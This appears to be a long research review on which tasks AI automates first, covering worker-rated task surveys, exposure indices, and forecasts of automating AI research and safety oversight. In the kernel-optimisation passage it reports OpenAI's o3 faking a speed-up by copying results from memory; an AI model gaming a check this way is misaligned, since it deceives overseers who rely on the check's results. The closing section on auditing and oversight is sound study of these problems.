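### Workers' ratings of 6,648 tasks

A much larger sample comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, started from the tasks in O*NET, so AI researchers didn't choose what to include. The survey worked as follows:

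1. GPT-4 picked out the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. It kept 11,768 of 18,786.
2. GPT-5 turned each task into realistic examples of about 150 words, with all the necessary information included.
3. Five models answered each example in no more than 700 words. The researchers drew them from a pool of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.
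4. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. Workers found 60% of the answers good enough to use unedited, and rated 27% as better than an average worker's.

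| Job family | Answers usable without edits | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 hours |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

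*Selected job families, from Mertens and colleagues.*

At first sight, these results count strongly against the claim that data availability sets the order of automation. AI did better at repair work than at computing, even though computing has abundant records and excellent ways to check the work. It did worst in law, which has centuries of written judgments.

But GPT-4 had already filtered most of the physical tasks out of the survey. The repairer's tasks that remained can be done in writing, such as explaining a fault to a customer, and the web has many such explanations. If a language model could attempt 20 of a repairer's 100 tasks and 90 of a lawyer's 100, it would complete about 14 of the repairer's tasks and 45 of the lawyer's at the success rates in the table. The claim about data availability also covers the tasks that GPT-4 removed, and the survey didn't measure success on those.

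The job families also differ in how long their tasks are and who graded them. Computing tasks took people about four times as long as repair tasks. Based on the survey's overall relationship between task length and success, that difference accounts for roughly 3.5 points of the 13-point gap between the two families. Lawyers may also be stricter graders than mechanics. Answers were limited to 700 words and produced without tools, which excludes much of what AI agents now do for programmers.

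Even so, the survey is evidence against a narrow version of the demonstration claim, in which a model needs many records of each particular task. Among tasks that a model can do in writing, fields differed by less than 20 percentage points. Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most job families, although one might expect larger gains in fields with better data. Transfer is the likely explanation, since a model that has learned to write clear instructions can use that skill in any trade.

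The survey offers some support for Narayanan's suggestion that a lack of verifiers holds AI back in law. But computing scored lower than office work despite having better verifiers, so verifiers can't explain the whole order.

### How well length predicts failure

Mertens and colleagues also measured how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and their result was very different from METR's. Both groups assumed that the logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) falls by a fixed amount each time task length doubles.

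In the MIT survey, the log-odds fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in length. METR's typical figure is a fall of 0.6 for each doubling. A tenfold increase is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ doublings, so METR's slope is $0.6 \times 3.32 \approx 1.99$ per tenfold increase, about seven times as steep.

Now take a task on which a model succeeds 60% of the time. The odds are $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. For a task ten times as long:

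- On the MIT slope, the odds are $1.5 \times e^{-0.27} \approx 1.15$, and the success rate is $1.15/2.15$, or about 53%.
- On METR's typical slope, the odds are $1.5 \times e^{-1.99} \approx 0.20$, and the success rate is $0.20/1.20$, or about 17%.

Mertens and colleagues applied their own method to METR's original data and got a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, which gives about 34%. This is lower than METR's figure, probably because it mixes strong and weak models, while METR's typical slope averages curves for single models. On either estimate, length matters several times as much for METR's tasks as for those in the survey.

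In the survey, task length barely predicted whether a worker would accept an answer. The pseudo-R², which would be close to 1 if length predicted the ratings perfectly, was 0.005. METR drops a benchmark from its main analysis when the slope for most models is below 0.25 per doubling of task length, because a time horizon then means little. The MIT slope is 0.08 per doubling, and the steepest slope for any job family, personal care and service, is only 0.12.

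Measurement error seems unlikely to explain why the MIT slope is so much flatter than METR's. Poor estimates of how long tasks take would flatten it, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the difference. Careless marking would also flatten it, but even if workers had tossed a coin for half of their ratings, a fall of 43 points would still show up as a fall of about 21. METR's shortest tasks don't seem to explain the difference either, since leaving them out barely changed its slope.

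The most plausible explanation is that the tasks differ in kind. METR's are mostly programming tasks with exact tests, where one mistake can ruin hours of work. A marketing plan can take a person ten hours without containing a chain of steps that all have to be right. A worker reading a 700-word plan may also forgive or miss a weak paragraph, while code has to pass every test. So strict checking may explain some of the steepness in software.

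The difficulty view therefore fits software well but most other written work poorly. In about half of the job families, including law, the slope couldn't be distinguished from zero. Difficulty may still matter there, because time is only one measure of it. Giving a good opinion on a contract may be hard whether it takes an hour or a week.

The flat slope also makes doubling times misleading. For the leading models in the survey, the log-odds of success rose by about 0.41 a year. Because task length hardly affects success, this modest rise doubles the time horizon every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than progress in software. With METR's slope, the same rise would double it every 17 or 18 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the success rate, which rose from 60% to 70% on 90-minute tasks between spring 2024 and summer 2025. If that pace continued, models would succeed on 88 to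 97% of the tasks by 2030, but they treat this as an upper bound.

### Ratings of every occupation

Testing AI on every task in the economy would be extremely expensive, so economists usually rate the tasks instead. An exposure index scores each occupation by how far AI could do or speed up its tasks. The best known comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou and colleagues, in which people and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the results describe what was technically feasible in early 2023, though people still cite them as if they described AI in general.

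Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to build an index that wouldn't go out of date, based on Erdil's theory. Three language models scored about 19,000 O*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on each of four factors:

- performance variance ($PV$), the gap between average and excellent workers, which stands in for how recently the skill evolved
- tacit knowledge ($TK$), know-how that people can't easily put into words
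- data abundance ($DA$), the amount of digital training data for the task
- the algorithmic gap ($AG$), how far the brain's way of learning the task is better than a neural network's

The exposure of occupation $j$ is the weighted average over its tasks $i$:

$$E_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}(PV_i + TK_i + DA_i + AG_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is 2 for tasks central to the occupation and 1 for the others. Since the formula adds all four factors, a high score for tacit knowledge or the algorithmic gap presumably means a small obstacle. Management, science and engineering ranked as most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least.

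Schaal's formula gives data a smaller role than the data claim does. A task with no data but top marks on the other three factors scores 1.5 out of 2, so it counts as highly exposed. Multiplying the factors, as in Karpathy's formula, would give the same task a score of zero. Schaal's equal weights are a reasonable starting point, but they aren't based on evidence about which factor matters most.

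#### Why agreement between indices proves little

Schaal's index has a correlation of 0.72 with that of Eloundou and colleagues, which Schaal takes as support for using AI to rate tasks. The correlation shows that two quite different sets of instructions lead to similar ratings, but neither index was compared with what AI went on to do, so it doesn't show that either is accurate. Language models produced both sets of ratings from the same short task descriptions, and they may have the same bias about which jobs computers are good at. Schaal acknowledges that the instructions may also have biased the ratings by using debugging software as an example of a task with abundant data.

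A high correlation can also come from one easy distinction. Suppose half of all occupations are physical and two indices both score them zero. Each index independently gives the desk jobs random scores with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The correlation across all occupations is then about 0.95, even though the indices have only the zero scores for physical jobs in common.

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) built an index of how easily a developer could train AI on each of 17,951 tasks by reinforcement learning. Physical tasks, about 44% of the total, automatically scored zero. Language models scored the others on eight properties, including how reliably a result can be checked, how easily a computer can simulate the setting and how soon feedback arrives.

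Across all tasks, this index has a correlation of 0.912 with the main index of Eloundou and colleagues. Among tasks that don't need a body, the correlation falls to 0.379, and the correlation with the version that human raters produced is −0.102. The two main indexes therefore agreed mostly about physical work, and AI raters agreed more with each other than with people. Schaal's 0.72 may have a similar explanation.

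Indices that don't use AI raters give different results. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combined several indices into one score. Individual ratings by language models had a correlation of 0.96 with the combined score, while an index based on patent text had a correlation of 0.07. Since most of the combined score came from language models, these correlations mainly show that the models' ratings agree with one another. Language models can still disagree about individual tasks. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a replication by Yin, Vu and Persico, in which three newer models applied the instructions of Eloundou and colleagues and gave the same label to only 57 to 73% of tasks.

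### Old predictions and recent use

One early index of automation risk is old enough to test properly. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They labelled 70 by hand with the help of machine learning researchers, then used an algorithm to extend the labels to the rest. They put 47% of American jobs at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. They predicted that transport, office support and factory work would be automated in a first wave, and jobs that need creativity or social skill much later.

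Frey and Osborne's predictions for office support have held up reasonably well, but many of their others have not. They gave taxi drivers an 89% probability of automation and heavy truck drivers 79%, but application developers, mathematicians and writers only about 4 or 5%. Thirteen years later, driverless taxis serve only some cities, while AI has reached a high standard in code, mathematics and prose. Frey and Osborne were right that handling objects would be an obstacle to automation, but creativity has been a much smaller one than they expected.

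A forecaster who counted data in 2013 would probably have done better than Frey and Osborne on software and writing, since the web already held huge amounts of both. But nobody then had a method for learning general skills from raw text, and the same forecaster could easily have been too optimistic about driving, because companies were recording plenty of miles. Schaal's index is negatively related to Frey and Osborne's and fits the past few years better, but the better fit is weaker evidence than it seems because Schaal built the index after seeing what language models could do.

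In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu built a version of the feedback claim into a growth forecast. Easy-to-learn tasks, such as boiling an egg, have a reliable measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. Hard-to-learn tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough and choosing a treatment, depend on many details of the situation and lack an objective measure of success. Early studies of AI mostly covered easy tasks, so Acemoglu expected smaller gains on hard ones. This adjustment lowered the predicted ten-year rise in productivity from at most 0.66% to less than 0.53%.

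A task can meet one of the two conditions in Acemoglu's definition, a good measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome, without meeting the other. Research mathematics has an excellent measure of success, but the link between a mathematician's first move and a finished proof is complex. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 suggest that the measure of success matters more than the simple link. The forecast therefore probably counts too many tasks as hard to learn, at least among tasks whose results can be checked well.

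Data on use mostly show the same division between desk work and physical work as ratings do, though they should be a better test. Schaal reports a correlation of more than 0.7 between the index of Eloundou and colleagues and use of Microsoft's Copilot. An index that only separated desk jobs from manual ones would also correlate fairly strongly, because people can hardly use a chatbot for physical tasks such as repairing a roof. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses a source closer to automation, the "skills" that people write for AI agents and share on GitHub, and matches them to 17,951 O*NET tasks. A shared skill shows that somebody wanted to hand over the task, but not that the agent did it well. Programmers also use GitHub far more than nurses or lawyers do, so the data will overstate how automated software work is.

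Employment figures are a less direct measure of what AI can do. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scored 19,265 tasks by how much they consist of carrying out work rather than judging it. Occupations that involved more execution shrank faster between 2022 and 2025 in sectors where more firms had used AI in 2017. This fits the idea that judgment is harder to automate. But the pattern disappeared when the study weighted AI use by employment, and the study couldn't separate AI use from software use in general.

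### The regression that would settle it

A regression can estimate the effect of each property of a task while holding the others constant. To compare the rival accounts, researchers would need something like

$$\ln \frac{p_{im}}{1-p_{im}} = a_m + b_1 \ln D_i + b_2 V_i + b_3 V_i \ln D_i + b_4 \ln H_i + b_5 A_i + b_6 I_i$$

Here $p_{im}$ is the success rate of model $m$ on task $i$, and $a_m$ is the model's general ability. $D_i$ is the number of demonstrations, $V_i$ the quality of the cheapest check, $H_i$ the time a skilled person needs, $A_i$ the evolutionary age of the skill, and $I_i$ the amount developers have spent on the task. As $a_m$ rises from one generation of models to the next, tasks pass a 50% success rate in the order set by the other terms.

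If the demonstration claim is right, $b_1$ should be positive and large, and if the feedback claim is right, so should $b_2$. If data explain the order and difficulty doesn't, $b_4$ should be close to zero once the data are in the equation. If the pass-rate argument is right, $b_3$ should be positive, because a check helps most when a model has learned enough from demonstrations to succeed sometimes.

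The measurements matter more than the equation. Researchers should sample tasks at random from O*NET, including physical ones. Experts should grade all the results, since otherwise tasks without an easy check would drop out of the sample. Researchers should count demonstrations in archives instead of using a language model's estimates, and should include records of related tasks to allow for transfer. They could measure $V_i$ by how often an easy check agrees with the experts.

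Researchers comparing tasks should also count the records that existed before AI could do each task. In the economic model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), work on a task produces data, the data help to automate it, and the automated task then produces more data. Researchers who counted afterwards would therefore find plentiful data wherever automation had succeeded, even if the data hadn't caused it.

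No published study seems to have used regression to compare how well data availability and task difficulty predict the order of automation across many tasks and occupations. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) makes a much smaller comparison, across languages. It tested models on applying a language's grammar to invented words. The number of speakers, a rough proxy for the amount of training data, predicted accuracy better than grammatical complexity did. This favours data over difficulty, but the number of speakers is a poor proxy. Swahili, for example, has about 150 million speakers but far less text online than many languages with fewer speakers.

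Most of the data for a rough version already exist. The MIT survey has success rates and the time tasks take humans, Schaal has scores for data abundance, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have scores for feedback. All three use O*NET's list of tasks, so researchers could match them task by task. Matching whole job families isn't enough. Construction, farming and maintenance have the lowest feedback scores and some of the highest success rates in the survey, but only because the feedback index gives physical tasks a zero and the survey excludes them. Even a careful match would cover only written tasks and would rely on AI raters that already have information about what AI can do.

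A more decisive comparison would focus on occupations with many demonstrations but poor feedback, or the reverse. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that the work of power plant operators and air traffic controllers produces little text but has clear results and immediate feedback. Writers, editors and physicists produce a lot of text that is hard to check. If demonstrations matter more, AI should master editing before it can run a power plant in a simulator, and if feedback matters more, the order should be reversed. The test should use simulators because safety rules will keep people in real control rooms long after AI could do the work.

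## Forecasting the automation of AI research

If data availability sets the order of automation, some parts of AI research should be automated much earlier than others. Researchers write code that a test suite can check in seconds, but they also decide which project deserves a month of the company's computing power, and nobody can check that decision quickly. Forecasters watch this job closely because AI that could do it would help build better AI, which could do it even faster. They call this loop recursive self-improvement, and a very fast version an intelligence explosion.

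### A list of research tasks

O*NET describes AI research too vaguely to track its automation. The closest occupation, computer and information research scientists, has 15 tasks, and the first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of more than 60 tasks in six categories. It splits a task whenever AI might plausibly take over the parts at very different times, and it splits most finely where the work needs "taste", as in deciding whether to try a training method on a larger scale.

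| Category | What it covers | Records of good work | How people can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, continue and fund | Few, mostly private | Results arrive months later |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Papers, mostly about ideas that worked | Experts' opinions now, experiments later |
| Build | Code and datasets | Huge amounts of public code | Tests for code, slower checks for datasets |
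| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving users | Company logs | Usually soon clear whether a system works |
| Analyze | Experiments, models and outside work | Papers and internal reports | Partly, by repeating the analysis |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Plenty of text | Readers' opinions |

*The categories are Epoch AI's. The last two columns are rough judgments.*

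If the data claim is right, AI should take over building and running early and deciding late. Epoch also rated how far AI already automated each task, on a scale where 0 means AI adds nothing, 3 means it does large parts of the task under close direction, and 5 means it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch calls these ratings "quite subjective", and they would be a weak test of the data claim because a rater who expects AI to automate checkable tasks first may score those tasks higher.

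Epoch suggested sorting companies' records of AI use into the same categories. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) did this for the tokens that coding agents produced for the company's researchers. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

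This order fits the claim about data availability, though token counts exaggerate the contrast. An agent may need thousands of lines to build a tool but only one paragraph to recommend a project, so planning would account for a small share of tokens even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue is better evidence that agents don't do all the planning.

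Task difficulty predicts different orders of automation depending on how we measure it. AI researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, described forming a hypothesis as quick and carrying it out as slow. If AI mastered tasks in order of the time people need, it should have learned to form hypotheses first. But few people may be good at choosing hypotheses, and if we measure difficulty by how few people do a task well, it predicts the order OpenAI found, with execution before hypotheses. The interviewees had also predicted that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they cited problems with reasoning, novelty and reliability, not a shortage of data.

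### Faster code and better recipes

Two tasks from this job show how much the available checks can differ. One is to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs an operation such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. An automatic check could work like this:

1. Run the old and new kernels on the same random inputs.
2. Reject the new one if its outputs differ by more than rounding error.
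3. Time both, and give a higher reward for a larger speed-up.

If each attempt takes eight seconds, one chip can check 10,800 attempts a day. The check meets all five of Wei's conditions, including partial credit, since a kernel that is 5% faster gets some reward. The model also starts from a working kernel, so it can learn without first needing a rare success. The check's answers and clock need protection from the model, because OpenAI's o3 once made a program appear faster by copying the result from the computer's memory.

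The other task is to choose a training recipe for a large model, including the mixture of data, the shape of the network and the rate at which the training algorithm changes the weights. A company can't be certain whether it chose well until the model is finished. If a full training run takes six weeks and occupies a large share of the company's chips, a company that does one run at a time gets eight or nine results a year and doesn't find out how the rejected recipes would have done.

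Researchers therefore test recipes on small models and extrapolate. Suppose that recipe A leaves a reducible loss of 1.00 on a small model and recipe B leaves 1.10, and that each tenfold increase in scale cuts A's reducible loss by 20% and B's by 25%.

| Scale of the run | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

A researcher who tests only the smallest size will choose the wrong recipe for the largest, but testing both recipes at the three smaller sizes will show B overtaking A. If cost rises in proportion to scale, those six runs cost about 22% as much as a single full run. Small experiments therefore make part of the choice fairly cheap to check. They can't reveal a fault that appears only at full size, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. If the feedback claim is right,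 AI should learn to run and compare small experiments well before it learns when their results are unreliable.

### Private records and research taste

The public record of AI research shows little of how people do it, because papers mostly describe methods that worked and leave out the failed versions that came before. A company can keep the settings, code and results of every run, and the messages in which researchers argued about what to try next. It can also produce more of these records quickly. OpenAI says that its active experimenters each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any earlier month since it began counting in January 2025.

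Work done with AI agents also produces records of human corrections. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Each intervention can show what an experienced researcher noticed and how they corrected it, and the public web has very few such demonstrations of judgment. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trains models on these records, but a forecaster who counts only public records will underestimate the data a leading company could use.

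These records could help to teach research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth testing before the results are in. Learning it from feedback would require predictions recorded beforehand and results to compare them with, including results for some ideas that good researchers would have rejected. Without results for rejected ideas, a model learns to choose among ideas that already looked promising, but not to recognise a good idea that looks bad. Company records will usually lack these results, because few people use scarce computing power on experiments they expect to fail.

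Larger experiments take longer to provide this feedback. Suppose a model picks the better of two recipes 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By the same arithmetic as for share prices, it takes about 100 comparisons for that advantage to be twice the usual chance variation. If a company did the 200 runs one at a time, they would take a little over a week at one hour each, but 23 years at six weeks each. Companies can therefore train a model's taste in small experiments now, but its taste in large ones has to come mostly from other sources.

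### What agents could do in 2026

In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Several teams noticed falling attendance at the regular sessions they held to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

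According to OpenAI's November update, agents now complete 46% of the tasks researchers give them that take people two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which is running a finished model to answer users (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

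The success with training runs fits both data claims. A company has logs of many earlier runs, and a run that has stopped or whose loss has shot up gives a clear signal. The failures with inference code fit less well, because programmers can test such code for correct output and speed, much as they test a kernel. Perhaps the complex tasks require changes throughout a large private system that has few public counterparts. But they may simply be so hard that models pass too rarely for a good check to help much. Either way, a forecast that all of a researcher's coding would be automated first would have been wrong about inference code.

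OpenAI's earlier success rates also leave out tasks without a clear result. The September analysis counted only tasks whose outcome could be established by a classifier, itself an AI agent, so the rates describe research with checkable outcomes better than research as a whole.

Outsiders struggle to fill this gap. METR's RE-Bench consists of machine learning engineering tasks and is one of three task collections behind METR's time horizons, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Fine-tuning a small model for a test is very different from running several projects with no clear criterion of success. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* lists two obstacles to better tests: the most important research happens inside companies, and realistic experiments need a lot of graphics chips. It is therefore hard to test models on choosing a recipe for much the same reason that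 it is hard to train them to do it.

Epoch has nonetheless built a test called InnovationEval, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) summarises the early evidence from it as "No". The METR update by Kinniment and colleagues gives similar evidence about judgment, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both results are compatible with OpenAI's figures, because an agent can finish many of the tasks researchers give it and still be unable to replace the researchers.

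### The part that stays slow

How much an agent speeds up research depends on the work it leaves alone. Suppose that AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and the rest does not change. A project that took 100 days now takes 8 days for the faster part and 20 for the rest. That is 28 days in total, so the whole becomes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share $a$ of the work by a factor $s$, the overall speed-up is

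$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

If the 80% took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed fivefold. The unchanged work has also grown from 20% of the project to 71%. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate to take up more of people's effort and become the bottlenecks.

The formula assumes that people do the same mix of work as before, but they can do more of whatever has become cheap. For example, a researcher might run ten experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run. Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the estimate, uses a model that allows for this:

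$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $U$ is how much more productive a researcher becomes, $\beta$ is the share of time that originally went into coding, and $g$ is how many times faster AI makes the coding. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily extra code can replace other work. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions. The model starts from Anthropic's figures for the second quarter of 2026, when contributors' code output had risen eightfold on average. If half of their time had originally gone into coding, the model gives these results:

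| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Implied speed-up in coding | Researcher's overall productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.9 times |

The overall figure hardly depends on $\sigma$ within this range. But with fixed proportions, code output could at most double, because researchers would soon spend all their time on the other half of the job. An eightfold rise seems to rule out such a strict bottleneck, unless much of the extra code has little value, which is a serious possibility. A response to the estimate describes testing more product ideas than before while finding good ones about as often.

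Faster researchers still need computing power, so overall progress speeds up less than their work does. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* gives a rough guess that tripling the speed of research labour makes overall progress about 1.6 times faster. If the same power law holds slightly beyond that point, speeding up labour 3.6 times would make progress about 1.7 times faster.

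Computing power appears to be scarce at OpenAI. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, and the chips assigned to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity that same week, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. A full-scale test of a training recipe takes the same amount of computing power whether a person or an AI proposed it, so more agents can produce more ideas without producing more test results.

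### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In an interview published on November 29, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the term covered AI helping researchers design networks, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not say that this process ran without people.

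Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, which Faisal describes as a sharp change from its earlier, slower pace. But AI could shorten the time between releases without making capabilities rise faster over the year, so more frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress.

Outside evaluators from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, reviewed internal data and found that the company's AI progress had clearly accelerated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR thinks capabilities on well-specified tasks are probably improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and that other causes probably contributed to the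 faster progress of late 2025.

The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

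METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can check the index but not the redacted evidence. The index also measures well-specified tasks, which AI should master first according to the feedback claim. A company could improve its models twice as fast on such tasks without improving them twice as fast at choosing research projects.

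This acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, meeting it requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research to be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, calling it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

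### What the forecasts assume

The most common forecasting method is to extend a trend. The scenario *AI 2027* extended the trend in METR's time horizons to predict when AI would surpass the best human coders and then automate research. Such forecasts are very sensitive to the doubling time. Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, near the limit of what METR could then measure reliably.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) | Horizon reaches a working year (2,000 hours) |
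|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Late 2026 | Mid-2027 |
| 4 months | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 6 months | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |

METR found doubling times across this whole range in 2025, so the forecast date for year-long tasks varies by more than two years even if the method is sound. On the difficulty view, the table is a reasonable forecast for research, since length is what makes a task hard. On the feedback view, it applies only to work with clear results, and the date of full automation depends on the other work. Epoch AI calls the underlying mistake streetlighting, after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there, since forecasters extend the trends that are easiest to measure instead of the ones they care about.

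Other forecasters start from what is happening inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. OpenAI's own target, which is not an independent forecast, is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

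Some of these forecasters recently expected much less. Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Their surprise is a reason to take short forecasts seriously, but it doesn't show that the trend will continue through the tasks that are hardest to check.

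Forecasts made task by task tend to predict slower automation. A researcher at Epoch AI estimated when AI would do parts of the researcher's own job well enough that the researcher would want to use the result. The estimates gave AI a 50% chance of doing the hardest-to-check work by late 2028 or early 2029. Moving an article from Google Docs to two websites, which is tedious but easy to check, got a 50% chance by mid-2028, after an AI browser had trouble with the footnotes. The dates are close together because the easy task needed computer use, which AI was then bad at. Computer use has since improved a lot, so the mid-2028 date may be too late, but the improvement is weaker evidence about the tasks that need judgment.

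#### Whether general ability will carry over

The best argument for the short forecasts is that AI may not need separate data for each part of the job. The strongest agents solved Brainfuck problems by writing Python, and models learned unfamiliar games by turning their rules into code. OpenAI's mathematical models went from questions with known answers to open problems. An agent that understands thousands of papers and can run its own experiments might acquire research taste in a similar way. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this a little. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

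In these examples of transfer, the models could test their ideas soon after having them, even with few or no records to learn from. A Brainfuck interpreter shows at once whether a program works, each move in a game reveals something about the rules, and a reader or proof checker can examine a finished proof. Large research decisions lack such quick tests. For example, someone choosing the recipe for a company's largest training run can test it only in small versions. Transfer may still help with these decisions, but the successes so far come from settings where the models could get feedback.

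Even partial transfer can have a large effect, however. In the bottleneck calculation, AI made 80% of the work ten times faster and left 20% unchanged, for a speed-up of 3.6. If AI also makes the remaining 20% twice as fast, perhaps by designing better small experiments, the 100-day project takes 18 days and the speed-up rises to 5.6. Doing the first 80% instantly and leaving the rest unchanged would give a speed-up of only 5. A forecaster who accepts the data claim should therefore pay most attention to small improvements in the work that is hardest to check.

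## Forecasting the automation of safety and oversight work

Much AI safety work is as hard to check as the largest research decisions. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and oversight means examining what they do. Companies want AI to take over part of both jobs because people can't read everything that models now write. If the feedback claim is right, AI will be late to learn the parts that lack a good check, perhaps after it has automated much of the research that makes models more capable.

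| Work | Demonstrations | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for known faults | Many public benchmarks, papers and programs | Fast automatic scores, which may not match behaviour in real use |
| Auditing models for hidden faults | Transcripts of earlier audits, many of them private | Someone can confirm a fault, but finding none proves little |
| Reviewing models' output | Plenty for code and ordinary writing, few for work that experts struggle to follow | Good if the reviewer can run or repeat the work, otherwise only opinions |
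| Devising training methods | Papers, mostly about methods that worked | Good for faults that a benchmark measures, poor for the rest |
| Judging whether a system is safe to deploy | A small number of published assessments | Late and hard to interpret, and a mistake could be catastrophic |

*The ratings are rough judgments.*

Knowing what to look for makes testing much easier. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the behaviour behind a real incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers first recreated the behaviour by hand, then built an automated tester that could bring it out from only a general description, though at first this took a lot of computing power. But the incident had little in common with what alignment tests usually look for. The researchers conclude that such testing still relies too much on highly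 skilled people, for example to design realistic scenarios.

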